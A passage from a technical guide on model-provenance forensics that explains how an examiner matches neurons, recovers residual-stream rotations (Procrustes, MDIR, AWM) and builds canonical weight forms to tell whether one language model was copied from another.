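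The table applies when the examiner folds both models' gains before computing anything from their weights. A dash means that the feature doesn't use that part of the model.

| Feature | Neuron reordering | Neuron rescaling in a gated MLP | Invertible changes inside attention | Residual rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values of G | unchanged | unchanged | – | unchanged |
| Singular values of W_V alone | – | – | changes | unchanged |
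| Entries of W_VW_O | – | – | unchanged | changes |
| HuRef's attention products | – | – | unchanged | unchanged |
| HuRef's MLP product with G | unchanged | changes | – | unchanged |
| HuRef's MLP product with U instead | unchanged | unchanged | – | unchanged |
| GhostSpec and SELF spectra | – | – | unchanged | unchanged |
| Matrix sizes in the spectral trace fingerprint | unchanged | changes | changes | unchanged |
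| Centred residual signature of UD | unchanged | unchanged | – | changes |
| Inner products between layers' products | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| CKA and REEF | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| FNF | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes, except under reordering |
| Trajectory fingerprint | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

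## Matching neurons between two networks

The examiner matches the suspect model's neurons to the base model's by scoring them in pairs and looking for the order with the highest total score.

### The assignment problem

Let S be an m × m matrix whose entry Sᵢⱼ measures the similarity between neuron i of the base model and neuron j of the suspect model. The assignment problem is to pair every row with a different column so that the chosen entries have the largest possible sum. Here is a case with three neurons:

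| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Base 2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Base 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Taking the largest available entry each time pairs base 1 with suspect 1 (0.9), then base 3 with suspect 3 (0.7). This leaves base 2 with suspect 2 (0.2), for a total of 1.8. Pairing base 1 with suspect 2 (0.8) instead reduces base 1's score by only 0.1 and lets base 2 pair with suspect 1 (0.85). With base 3 still paired with suspect 3, the total is 2.35, the highest of the six possible matchings.

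Exact solvers such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best order without trying every one. Their worst-case running time grows with m³. For a layer of 14,336 neurons, S has about 206 million entries and takes up 0.8 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry. m³ is about 2.9 × 10¹², so at a billion steps per second the worst case takes about 50 minutes per layer, or 26 hours for the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. Good solvers usually finish much sooner, and an examiner can match the layers in parallel. The running time is therefore an inconvenience when checking one suspect model, but becomes a real obstacle when there are thousands.

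For a lightly changed copy, the examiner may not need a solver. No order can total more than the sum of each row's largest entry, so if those entries all lie in different columns, they form the best assignment. In the example, rows 1 and 2 both have their largest entry in column 1, so this shortcut doesn't work.

The similarity also has to allow for the rescaling in a gated MLP. A negative factor changes the sign of the cosine similarities for both the up column and the down row, but their product stays the same. After folding the gains, an examiner can therefore use

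Sᵢⱼ = cos(gᵢ, g′ⱼ) + cos(uᵢ, u′ⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ),

where g, u and d are a neuron's gate column, up column and down row, and the primes mark the suspect model. (Matching on the gate and up columns separately gives two orders to check against each other, which is the basis of a statistical test.) This formula assumes that both residual streams use the same coordinates, so the examiner first has to undo any rotation.

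### Weight matching

In a network with several hidden layers and no residual stream, the layers' orders depend on one another. A neuron's incoming weights follow the order of the layer before it, and its outgoing weights follow the order of the layer after it. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proved that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard if the network has more than two weight matrices, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their weight-matching algorithm solves one layer at a time:

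1. Start with the neurons of both networks in their stored order.
2. Choose a layer and hold the order of its neighbours fixed. Let X and Y be the first network's matrices into and out of the layer, and X′ and Y′ the second network's, with the neighbours' current orders applied.
3. Solve the assignment problem for S = XᵀX′ + YY′ᵀ. The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights.
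4. Do the same for every other layer, in random order, and repeat until no order changes.

Every change raises the total similarity, and there are only finitely many orders, so the algorithm must stop. It may stop at an order that no single-layer change can improve but that isn't the best overall.

Matching neurons by their incoming weights alone can pair the wrong ones. Suppose two networks each have one input and two neurons, with incoming weights 1 and 1.01. The outgoing weights are 1 and 0 in the first network, and 0 and 1 in the second. If a matching's score is the sum of the products of paired weights, the incoming weights give 2.0201 for keeping the order and 2.02 for swapping it. Keeping the order pairs each neuron that affects its network's output with one that doesn't. Including the outgoing weights adds 1 to the score for swapping and nothing to the score for keeping the order,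 so swapping scores higher.

Matching also works better when the algorithm passes over the layers repeatedly. Ainsworth and colleagues merged two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by averaging their aligned weights. The merged network was 51% accurate, but only about 7% accurate when they stopped the algorithm after one pass.

Matching neurons is easier in transformers. Every MLP reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so once both networks' streams use the same coordinates, the order of neurons in one MLP doesn't depend on the order in any other. Matching each layer's MLP neurons is then a single assignment problem that can be solved exactly.

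Attention heads can be matched the same way. Theus and colleagues compare heads through the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, and find the order that minimizes the sum of squared differences between entries. With grouped-query attention, an examiner can first find the best order of the query heads for each pair of groups, one from each network, then use the resulting totals to match the groups. For Llama 3 8B, this means solving 64 matching problems of size 4 × 4 and one of size 8 × 8 in each layer.

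### Activation matching

An examiner can compute Sᵢⱼ from activations instead of weights. This involves running the same text through both models, recording each neuron's activation on each token, and using the correlation between two neurons' activations as Sᵢⱼ. Each layer is then a separate assignment problem, even in a network without a residual stream.

Matching neurons by their activations is particularly useful for disguised copies because rotating the residual stream doesn't change the activations inside an MLP. The examiner can therefore recover the neuron order before finding the rotation. In a gated MLP, the gate values σ(xG) are the best activations to record because the permitted rescalings don't affect them.

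The text has to be varied enough to tell neurons apart. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) found two neurons in an image classifier whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 on the inputs they examined, although their weights had a cosine similarity of −0.02. They also designed a single input that made every neuron in a layer respond differently. After further training equal to 1% of the original run, matching neurons by their responses to this input returned only 10% of them to their original positions. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) instead groups neurons' outputs on the training data into clusters and uses these to build a code for each neuron that can tolerate some later tuning.

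### Optimal-transport fusion and learned permutations

Optimal-transport fusion, which Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi introduced in 2020, allows fractional matches, so a neuron might be matched 60% to one neuron in the other network and 40% to another. If all neurons count equally and the method adds no smoothing, its activation-based version reduces to one-to-one matching.

Fractional matches help if two networks spread the same computation differently across their neurons, or if one network is wider. But these matches mix neurons, which generally changes what a network computes. When Theus and colleagues used fractional matches, their merged models improved, but the realigned model no longer computed exactly the same function, so an examiner trying to undo a reordering needs one-to-one matches.

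A fourth method learns the permutations by training. It averages the two networks' weights, measures the loss of the resulting network on real data, and adjusts the permutations to reduce that loss. Since a permutation can't change gradually, the algorithm adjusts an unrestricted set of numbers and uses the nearest permutation whenever it computes the loss. This method produced the best merges in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, but it needed by far the most computation. It is also the least useful as evidence of copying, because it looks for an order that makes the averaged network perform well, whether or not the weights have a common origin.

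Weight matching is usually an examiner's best first choice because it needs no data and took between 3 seconds and about 3 minutes on the image networks that Ainsworth and colleagues timed. Activation matching is better if a rotation makes the weights impossible to compare.

### Git Re-Basin's results and their correction

Researchers who merge networks judge an alignment by interpolating between the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The loss barrier is the largest amount, over λ between 0 and 1, by which the loss of (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ exceeds the same weighted average of the two networks' losses. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is close to zero. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that two sufficiently wide networks trained on the same task almost always have this property once the neurons of one are reordered to match the other's.

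Git Re-Basin gave this conjecture its best-known support. After alignment, the barrier disappeared between simple networks that classify handwritten digits. It also disappeared between very wide ResNets, a common type of image network, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%. A barrier remained between narrow networks and between networks early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two tiny networks that both classify their data perfectly but have a barrier between them under all four possible reorderings. They concluded that connectivity comes from how training finds solutions, and that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it.

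Two months later, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced the ResNet result to an unusual choice of normalisation. ResNets normally use BatchNorm, which rescales activations by fixed amounts once the network is trained, but the Git Re-Basin code used LayerNorm, which recomputes the scale for every input. At eight times the normal width, the average of two aligned networks scored 90.3% on CIFAR-10 with LayerNorm but only 32.3% with BatchNorm.

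Aligned neurons in independent networks typically had a correlation of only about 0.4. Averaging two signals with equal variance and correlation 0.4 gives a signal with (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 of that variance. This 30% loss compounds from layer to layer until the last layers barely respond to the input. LayerNorm partly corrects for the loss at each layer, but BatchNorm doesn't.

Jordan and colleagues restored each neuron's mean and variance after averaging. This raised the BatchNorm score from 32.3% to 94.4% and the accuracy of merged ImageNet networks from below 1% to 56.5%, about 20 percentage points below the originals. Ainsworth and colleagues later adopted a similar correction for their own ImageNet experiment. So the zero barrier on CIFAR-10 was real, but alignment alone didn't produce it in standard ResNets.

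Git Re-Basin merges more than two models by repeatedly aligning each one with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticizes this method because an average of unaligned networks usually performs badly and so makes a poor target. It merges models in pairs instead. An examiner with several suspect models should likewise align each one directly with the base model.

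### Independently trained transformers

Reordering neurons and heads isn't enough to align independent transformers, because their residual streams also differ by a rotation. Theus and colleagues alternated between finding the orders and finding a rotation. They tested this on small vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, and on two six-layer models in the style of GPT-2. These are the barriers they measured, with lower numbers better:

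| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with a rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learning barely changed the orders from weight matching, and nearly all the improvement came from refining the rotation. The language models still had a barrier of 0.41, enough to multiply perplexity by about 1.5. They were tiny by current standards, so this experiment can't show whether large language models would align as well.

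A low barrier after learned alignment is no evidence of descent, since models with no common weights can have one. A low barrier without any alignment is stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights have linear mode connectivity, as do networks that shared a short period of training at the start. But the test isn't reliable, because fine-tuned language models that generalise in different ways can have a barrier between them even when they share a base.

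Some unusual architectures can also produce a match without common descent. If the designer fixes some weights permanently, or blocks different inputs to different neurons, independent training runs may put the same feature on the same neuron. Bürgin and colleagues showed that whether this happens depends on the inputs as well as the design. A neuron that doesn't receive one pixel, for example, may recover that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels, and the neurons then remain interchangeable. The MLP matrices of an ordinary transformer have no such fixed differences between neurons.

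### Recovering the order of a copied network

Undoing a reordering uses the same algorithms but is much easier because an exact answer exists. Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network with a known random permutation, and weight matching recovered it exactly after three or four passes over the layers. De Sousa Trias and colleagues matched each neuron to the one with the most similar weights, without an assignment solver. After fine-tuning an image classifier for 2% of its original training time, they restored every neuron in the test layer to its original position.

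By a rough calculation, neurons can still be matched after further training has changed their weights substantially. If a gate column has 4,096 random weights, its cosine similarity with an unrelated column is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. The highest among 14,336 unrelated columns is about 0.06, and the highest across all 206 million pairs in the layer is about 0.09. If fine-tuning adds a change at right angles to the original column and r times as long, the similarity between the old and new columns is 1/√(1 + r²). At r = 4.9 this is still 0.2, more than twice the highest similarity expected between unrelated columns.

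The margin between correct and wrong pairs is smaller in real networks, because trained columns often share some common directions, which makes wrong pairs more similar, and fine-tuning can push many neurons the same way. The calculation still explains why the order of the neurons can survive training that changes most of the weights considerably.

Matching is slow compared with computing an invariant. In Thakur and Khoury's tests on small GPT-2-style models, alignment took 76 times as long as computing their centred residual signature. An examiner with many candidate base models can first narrow the list using invariants, then match neurons only for the models that remain.

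### Signs of a failed match

A solver always returns an order, even for two unrelated models, so the examiner has to check whether the order reflects a real correspondence between neurons. One check is to compare each neuron's score with its assigned partner against its scores with the other candidates. In a recent copy, most neurons score near 1 with one partner and far lower with all others. If a neuron's best candidates score 0.12, 0.11 and 0.11, the choice between them is close to arbitrary. In the three-neuron example, base 1's assigned partner scores 0.8 and another candidate scores 0.9, so that pair is weak evidence on its own.

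Near-ties at high similarity are less worrying because, as De Sousa Trias and colleagues note, the order of identical neurons doesn't matter.

The matched similarity may also be low throughout a layer. Jordan and colleagues found activation correlations of about 0.4 between matched neurons in independent image networks, though language models need their own baseline. Matches at that level suggest that the networks learned some similar features, whereas an undisturbed copy has correlations close to 1.

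A matching is also less trustworthy if it depends on the starting point. To check, the examiner can shuffle the suspect's neurons at random, run the procedure again, and see whether it pairs the same neurons. A single assignment problem without ties always passes this test, but a procedure that alternates between layers, or between orders and a rotation, can give a different matching each time. In Theus and colleagues' vision transformers, learned matching reached a zero barrier within one or two passes over the data when it started from the weight-matching solution, but still had a barrier after 15 passes when it started from the stored order.

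Low weight similarity doesn't rule out copying if the activations match well, because a rotated copy shows the same pattern. An examiner who finds activation correlations near 1 and weight similarities near 0 should keep the neuron order found by matching activations and use it to solve for the rotation.

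## Undoing reordering and rotation of the residual stream

To solve for a rotation, an examiner needs pairs of vectors, one from each model, that would be equal if nobody had rotated the stream. Neurons matched by their activations provide such pairs, and so do the rows of the embedding matrices, which need no matching because each row belongs to a known token.

### Why to start with the embeddings

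A copier can renumber neurons, heads and channels freely because nothing outside the network refers to them. But each embedding row belongs to a token listed in the tokenizer, the table the model needs to turn text into token numbers. A copier who shuffles the rows has to change this table to match, so the examiner can still pair the two models' rows by their text.

Rotation changes the embedding E only to ER, whereas the copier can also change the columns of W_Q or G. No gains act between the embedding and the stream, so this step needs no folding. A vocabulary is also much larger than the stream's width. Qwen2.5 0.5B has 151,665 tokens and a width of 896, so its embedding supplies about 136 million numbers to determine a rotation with 400,960 free parameters.

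If the models have different tokenizers, the examiner keeps only the tokens that appear in both vocabularies. Zhang and Goldstein note that most vocabularies share single bytes, common words such as "take" and word parts such as "-tion". The solution can be unique only if there are at least as many shared tokens as channels.

### The Procrustes solution

Let E and E′ hold the shared tokens' embeddings in the base and suspect models, in the same order. The Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖ER − E′‖², the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

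1. Expanding the square gives ‖ER‖² + ‖E′‖² − 2 tr(RᵀEᵀE′). R preserves lengths, so the first two terms are fixed, and R has to maximise the trace.
2. Write the singular value decomposition of the d × d matrix EᵀE′ as LΣNᵀ. The trace becomes tr(RᵀLΣNᵀ) = tr(ZΣ), where Z = NᵀRᵀL.
3. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal and none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of Z, so it can't exceed the plain sum of the singular values.
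4. It reaches that sum when Z = I, which gives R = LNᵀ.

The solution, LNᵀ, keeps the two outer factors and discards the singular values. It is called the polar factor of EᵀE′. If the suspect's embedding E′ is exactly ER, then EᵀE′ = (EᵀE)R, and the polar factor is R as long as E has full rank.

Two tokens are enough to recover a rotation in two dimensions. The rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns the embeddings (1, 7) and (2, 1) into (−5, 5) and (0.4, 2.2). If the original embeddings are the rows of E and the rotated ones are the rows of E′, then EᵀE′ has rows (−4.2, 9.4) and (−34.6, 37.2). For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) and a positive determinant, the first row of the polar factor is (a + d, b − c), scaled to length 1. In this example, the first row is (33, 44)/55 = (0.6, 0.8), which matches the original rotation.

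Uniformly rescaling the stream changes only Σ, so it doesn't affect the answer. Zeng and colleagues show that a copier can rescale the stream exactly by also adjusting the small constant inside RMSNorm.

### MDIR and the search for a nearby permutation

The Procrustes problem has a solution for any two models, related or not, so the existence of R is not evidence that they are related. Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR (Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction), tests whether R is close to a permutation. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves R close to the identity, and shuffling the channels leaves it close to some other permutation. For independent models, R should not be close to any permutation.

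MDIR computes the polar factor R from the shared tokens, then solves an assignment problem to find the permutation P that best matches R. The score is the trace c = tr(PRᵀ), the sum of n entries of R, one from each row and column, where n is the width of the residual stream. The score is n when one model is an exact reordered copy of the other.

To judge the score, Zhang and Goldstein assume that for independent models every rotation is equally likely. The sum along any one permutation chosen in advance then behaves much like a standard normal variable, and its chance of reaching c falls roughly as exp(−c²/2). Because the solver picks the best of n! permutations, they multiply by n!:

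p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2).

They prove the exponent for large n and leave out a constant factor, so the bound is approximate.

For n = 896, the natural logarithm of n! is about 5,199. A trace of 94.5 gives c²/2 ≈ 4,465, so the bound is e⁷³⁴, which is far above 1, and the result isn't significant. A trace of 325.9 gives c²/2 ≈ 53,105, so the bound is about e⁻⁴⁷⁹⁰⁶, or roughly 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The bound drops below 1 at a trace of about 102, which is 11% of the maximum. At a width of 4,096, it drops below 1 at a trace of about 245, which is 6% of the maximum.

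The assumption that all rotations are equally likely is exact if one model's embedding consists of independent Gaussian numbers. It would also hold for trained embeddings, which don't have this form, if training treated all directions alike, because rotating the starting weights would then rotate the result, but Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared the coordinates of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with those of other models while gradually rotating the axes. In nearly every comparison, the original axes matched better than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best possible alignment. Independent models may therefore score somewhat higher than the formula allows. An exponent like −20,806 shouldn't be taken literally, although a trace three times the threshold is still hard to explain without shared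 weights.

MDIR's first step also misses copies in which the sign of every channel has been flipped. It searches only unsigned permutations, and the flip turns R into −I, for which the best trace is zero. Allowing signed permutations fixes this. It multiplies the number of candidates by 2ⁿ, but for n = 896 that raises the threshold only from 102 to 108.

The other, more serious limitation is that the embedding test misses copying if the copier applies a random rotation. MDIR recovers the rotation correctly, but the recovered matrix is no closer to a permutation than one from an independent model. Zhang and Goldstein accept that a failed embedding test doesn't rule out copying. When the test fails, they use the fitted rotation to undo the change in the other matrices and repeat the test there. They describe this step but don't report testing it on a rotated copy.

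### Adding noise and replacing the tokenizer

Zhang and Goldstein tried two ways of hiding a copy from MDIR. In the first, they added random noise to the embeddings of Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B. When the noise was as large as the weights, the trace was still 99.8% of its maximum for Qwen and 99.2% for Llama. Entry-by-entry cosine similarity fell to 0.707, and the models were nearly useless. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, fell from 50.4% to 27.1%. Even at three times this noise level, the trace was 98% of its maximum for Qwen and 93% for Llama.

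MDIR can tolerate so much noise because EᵀE′ adds up contributions from every token. The common part grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. This experiment provides little evidence about how MDIR handles changes that push many tokens in the same direction, as further training can.

In the second test, Zhang and Goldstein removed Qwen2.5 0.5B's original embeddings. They gave the model a different tokenizer with 50,277 tokens, set all the new embeddings to zero and kept Qwen's other weights. They then trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens of web text.

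| Training tokens | Trace | Bound on p | Channels in original position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | not significant | 110 of 896 |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ | 828 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ | 896 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ | 896 |

The new embeddings had to work with layers that still used the old coordinates, so training moved shared tokens towards positions those layers could use. Replacing the tokenizer therefore doesn't hide the origin of the other layers for long. Starting the new embeddings at zero probably helped, since training had no random values to undo.

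The p-value in the first row of the table understates the evidence. A random order leaves about one channel in its original position on average, and the chance that it leaves at least 110 there is at most 1/110!, or less than 10⁻¹⁷⁸. The factor n! in MDIR's bound accounts for a search over all orders, which isn't needed if the copier kept the original order. An examiner should therefore test the stored order separately before searching.

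### AWM and signed permutations

AWM starts from the columns of the embeddings instead. Each column holds one channel's values for all the shared tokens. Zeng and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between every column of E and every column of E′, then solve the assignment problem using the absolute values. The sign of each matched similarity shows whether the copier flipped that channel's sign. The matches and signs together give a signed permutation, which is a reordering combined with sign flips.

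The method applies the signed permutation to the rows of the base model's W_Q and W_K, then compares each matrix with the suspect model's counterpart using CKA corrected for small samples. Rotating the RoPE planes doesn't affect this comparison. The final score is the average over both matrices and all layers. The calculation takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer GPU.

Finding a signed permutation takes much less data than finding a general rotation. Zeng and colleagues report that AWM still works with about 100 shared tokens, whereas a unique Procrustes solution would need 4,096 for a model of width 4,096.

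They restrict the search to signed permutations because they believe RMSNorm rules out other rotations. It does so only while its gains are unequal and stay in the normalisation layer. A copier who first multiplies the gains into the weight matrices that follow can use any rotation.

AWM would probably miss such a copy. At width 4,096, a random rotation has entries of about 1/64, so each new column mixes thousands of old ones and resembles none of them. The solver would return an almost arbitrary order, and CKA would then compare mismatched rows. AWM scored 100% on five models after what Zeng and colleagues call orthogonal transformations, but the transformations they derive act inside the query and key matrices and leave the residual stream unchanged.

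Using Procrustes alignment in the first step should close this gap. The examiner would fit R on the embeddings, fold both models' gains into the query weights, and use CKA to compare RᵀΓW_Q with Γ′W_Q′, where Γ and Γ′ hold the base and suspect models' gains. An exact rotated copy scores 1 unless the copier also scaled the RoPE planes unequally. A base model with LayerNorm has to be converted to RMSNorm first, since the copier would have rotated the converted version. Neither the MDIR paper nor the AWM paper tests this combination.

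Zeng and colleagues avoid fitting a rotation inside the query and key matrices because it would introduce up to d² adjustable numbers, about as many as the matrix itself contains. This objection is weaker for embeddings, which have many more rows than columns, but a rotation still fits noise more easily than a signed permutation does. It therefore makes sense to try the signed permutation first and fit a general rotation only if that fails.

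### Checking a fitted rotation on unused layers

How well R fits the embeddings is a poor measure of descent. Even if both embeddings contain only independent random numbers, the best rotation raises their cosine similarity from about zero to 0.07 with 151,665 tokens and 896 channels, and to 0.75 with only 896 tokens. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found the same effect in real models when they fitted rotations between sets of word vectors from different language models. The fitted similarity averaged 0.77, but it was still 0.40 after they shuffled the words so that the pairs were meaningless.

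The angles of the fitted rotation also don't establish whether one model derives from another. When Theus and colleagues aligned independent transformers, these angles were spread almost evenly around the circle, as they would be if someone had copied a model and applied a random rotation.

A better test uses the fact that a rotated copy has the same R in every layer. The examiner can fit R once and then use it to predict weights that played no part in the fit:

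1. Fit R on most of the shared tokens and measure how well it maps the rest. A poor result here means that R has mostly fitted noise.
2. Fold both models' gains.
3. Without refitting R, compare RᵀG with the suspect's gate matrix, and DR with its down matrix, in every layer.
4. Do the same for products such as UD and W_VW_O, where the prediction for a base model's product M is RᵀMR.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with models known to be independent of the base model, and with rotations fitted on shuffled tokens.

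The gate matrix is especially useful because the copier can only reorder its columns. After the examiner undoes the rotation, each gate column of an exact copy should match one column of the original with a similarity close to 1, far above the 0.09 or so that unrelated columns reach. An examiner who has already matched the neurons by their activations doesn't need to search for these pairs. The examiner can apply the rotation found from the embeddings and the neuron order found from the activations, then check whether the gate weights agree with both.

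For the products, the examiner should first subtract the identity part, as in Thakur and Khoury's centred signatures. A multiple of the identity is the same after any rotation, so it would raise the score even for a wrong R. Unrelated 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with independent entries would then typically have a similarity of around 1/4,096. Trained matrices have more structure, so the comparison with independent models matters.

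If a copier has replaced the embeddings and trained them too briefly for the old coordinates to return, the examiner can fit R on matched neurons from half the layers and check it on the other half. Theus and colleagues' weight matching fits one rotation to all the weights along the residual path, which suits merging but leaves no weights to check the rotation on. If the file contains extra matrices on the skip connections, as in sliced models, the rotation can change from block to block, so each block needs its own fit and its own held-out weights for the check.

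### Why independent embeddings partly align

Other layers still need to be checked even when some tokens are held back from the fit, because a rotation fitted between independent models can also work on the held-back tokens. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products differ only by a rotation. If two models learn from similar text that "dog" is close to "puppy" and far from "carburettor", the inner products of their embeddings become similar, and some rotation will map one set roughly onto the other even if the models have no weights in common.

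Murphy and Brostow found considerable agreement of this kind. They compared 23 language models from five families using the output-matrix vectors of 1,456 words. Between families, the CKA of these vectors averaged 0.64. For each word, they also computed the direction in a hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer these directions for 300 other words. Adding a transferred direction to the second model's hidden state changed its predictions much as that model's own direction did. The rotation achieved 92% of what the best unrestricted linear map could.

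Even models trained on different languages show this. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between the hidden states of separately trained single-language models. At the best layer, the nearest neighbour after rotation was the correct counterpart 98.1% of the time for English and French, and 98.7% for English and Russian.

Input embeddings agree less consistently. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) compared the 100 nearest neighbours of each token in several multilingual models. Averaged over 45,000 shared tokens, the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model had 5 to 10 neighbours in common with models from other families, and the 3-billion-parameter version had 15 to 20, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models of different sizes in one family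 place 20,000 tokens at similar angles to one another. Most GPT-2 and Llama 3 models did, but Gemma 2 models showed little similarity. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output matrices, only the output matrices agreed well. The Llama results are weak evidence about independent models because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model.

MDIR's test has an advantage, though, because similar meanings don't make R resemble a permutation. Zhang and Goldstein trained four models with 291 million parameters, using two sets of starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights had clearly matching channels even when their data differed, but sharing only the data produced no significant match. The test can't be used after a general rotation, so the examiner then has to rely on the unused layers. Independent models may agree slightly even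 there, since weight matching with a single rotation partly aligned Theus and colleagues' independent GPT-2-style models.

Tokens that almost never occur in the training text can help show whether two models match because one derives from the other or because both learned similar meanings. Lee and colleagues found some tokens whose relations to their neighbours were completely different between models, and suggest that these tokens still have roughly their random starting values. If a model's input embedding is separate from its output embedding, a token that never appears in training gets no gradient in the input embedding, and only weight decay can change its row, by shrinking it. A fine-tuned copy inherits such rows from its base model, whereas independent models each start with their own random values. An examiner can fit R on common tokens and then test it on these rows. If R maps them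 correctly, similar training text can't be the reason.

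## Putting one model's weights into a canonical form

Matching neurons and fitting rotations compare two models at a time. To find every relationship in a catalogue of 10,000 models, an examiner would have to align almost 50 million pairs. With a canonical form, the examiner would process each model once, store the results and look up each new suspect in an ordinary search index. A hash, which is a short digest that is the same whenever two files hold the same numbers, would be enough to find an exact copy.

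*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) sets three requirements for a canonical form: all equivalent versions of a network lead to it, it is as close to unique as possible, and a definite algorithm computes it from the weights. These requirements aren't hard to meet for a transformer, but it is hard to find a form that changes only slightly after a small change to the weights.

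### Building the form step by step

Each step removes one kind of symmetry and has to leave the results of the earlier steps intact.

1. Fold the gains into the next matrices, after converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm if necessary.
2. Choose a basis for the residual stream. The matrix EᵀE is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors. Put them in the columns of V, largest eigenvalue first, then replace E with EV, every reading matrix W with VᵀW and every writing matrix W with WV. A rotated copy has the embedding ER and the eigenvectors RᵀV, and ERRᵀV is EV again.
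3. Fix the values and outputs of each head. Write W_VW_O as LΣNᵀ, keeping only the d_v singular values that can differ from zero, and store LΣ^½ as the new W_V and Σ^½Nᵀ as the new W_O.
4. Fix the queries and keys. Without RoPE, step 3 works on W_QW_Kᵀ too. With RoPE, turn each plane until its two key columns are perpendicular and the longer one comes first, then rescale until the plane's query and key weights have the same overall size. (Query-key normalisation needs its own version of this step.)
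5. Rescale each up column and its down row to equal length.
6. Sort the neurons by the length of their gate columns, and the heads by the size of W_VW_O.
7. Fix the signs, since an eigenvector or singular vector can equally well point the other way. Make the largest entry of each embedding column positive, ignoring signs when picking the largest, and flip that channel throughout the model to match. Then treat the value, key and up columns the same way, flipping their partners with them.

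The even split of Σ in step 3 is a convention, and *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) uses it too. *CLOVER* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a pruning method, puts all the singular values into one factor instead. Either choice works as long as the examiner makes the same one every time. The even split doesn't harm the model either. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) used it to rewrite the value and output matrices of OPT-1.3B, and the model's next-token accuracy on code went from 70.457% to 70.456%.

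In grouped-query attention, several heads share one W_V, so the examiner should place their output matrices side by side and decompose the single product W_V[W_O1, W_O2, …]. Reordering the heads within the group only reorders the blocks of this product, so L and Σ don't change.

Step 3 can decompose the large product without computing it. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) does this for LoRA adapters, which store a fine-tuning change as the product of two thin matrices. It factors each thin matrix into a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small square matrix, multiplies the two small matrices together, and decomposes only the result. This cut the time per adapter matrix from 73 milliseconds to 0.8. With this method, step 3 for Llama 3 8B requires 256 decompositions of 128 × 128 matrices.

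Step 5 picks the version with the smallest sum of squared weights. An up column of length 4 and a down row of length 1 contribute 16 + 1 = 17 to this sum. Rescaling both to length 2 reduces that to 4 + 4 = 8. The even split in step 3 follows the same rule. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) used this rule and then sorted by length. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) instead scales the incoming weights to length 1.

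We can apply steps 5 and 6 to the two-neuron ReLU network from the beginning, using each neuron's incoming weights in place of the up and gate columns. Neuron one then has incoming weights (1.12, 3.37) and an outgoing weight of 3.56, and neuron two has incoming weights (1.19, −1.19) and an outgoing weight of 1.68. The swapped network and the network rescaled by 10 both give the same numbers in the same order.

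### Rounding and hashes

Two models that are equal in algebra will produce the same hash only if their stored weights also match exactly. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026), which searches for equivalent versions of a model that compress into smaller files, distinguishes changes that are exact in algebra from those that remain exact when the weights are stored in 16 or 32 bits. Its strict search uses changes such as reordering and scaling by powers of two, and accepts a version only if its sampled outputs exactly match the original's.

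Sorting undoes a pure reordering bit for bit, so the hashes match. But changing even one bit changes the whole hash, and a rotation introduces rounding errors that do this. Comparing hashes of the canonical forms therefore detects only the simplest disguises and misses every fine-tuned copy.

### Near-ties

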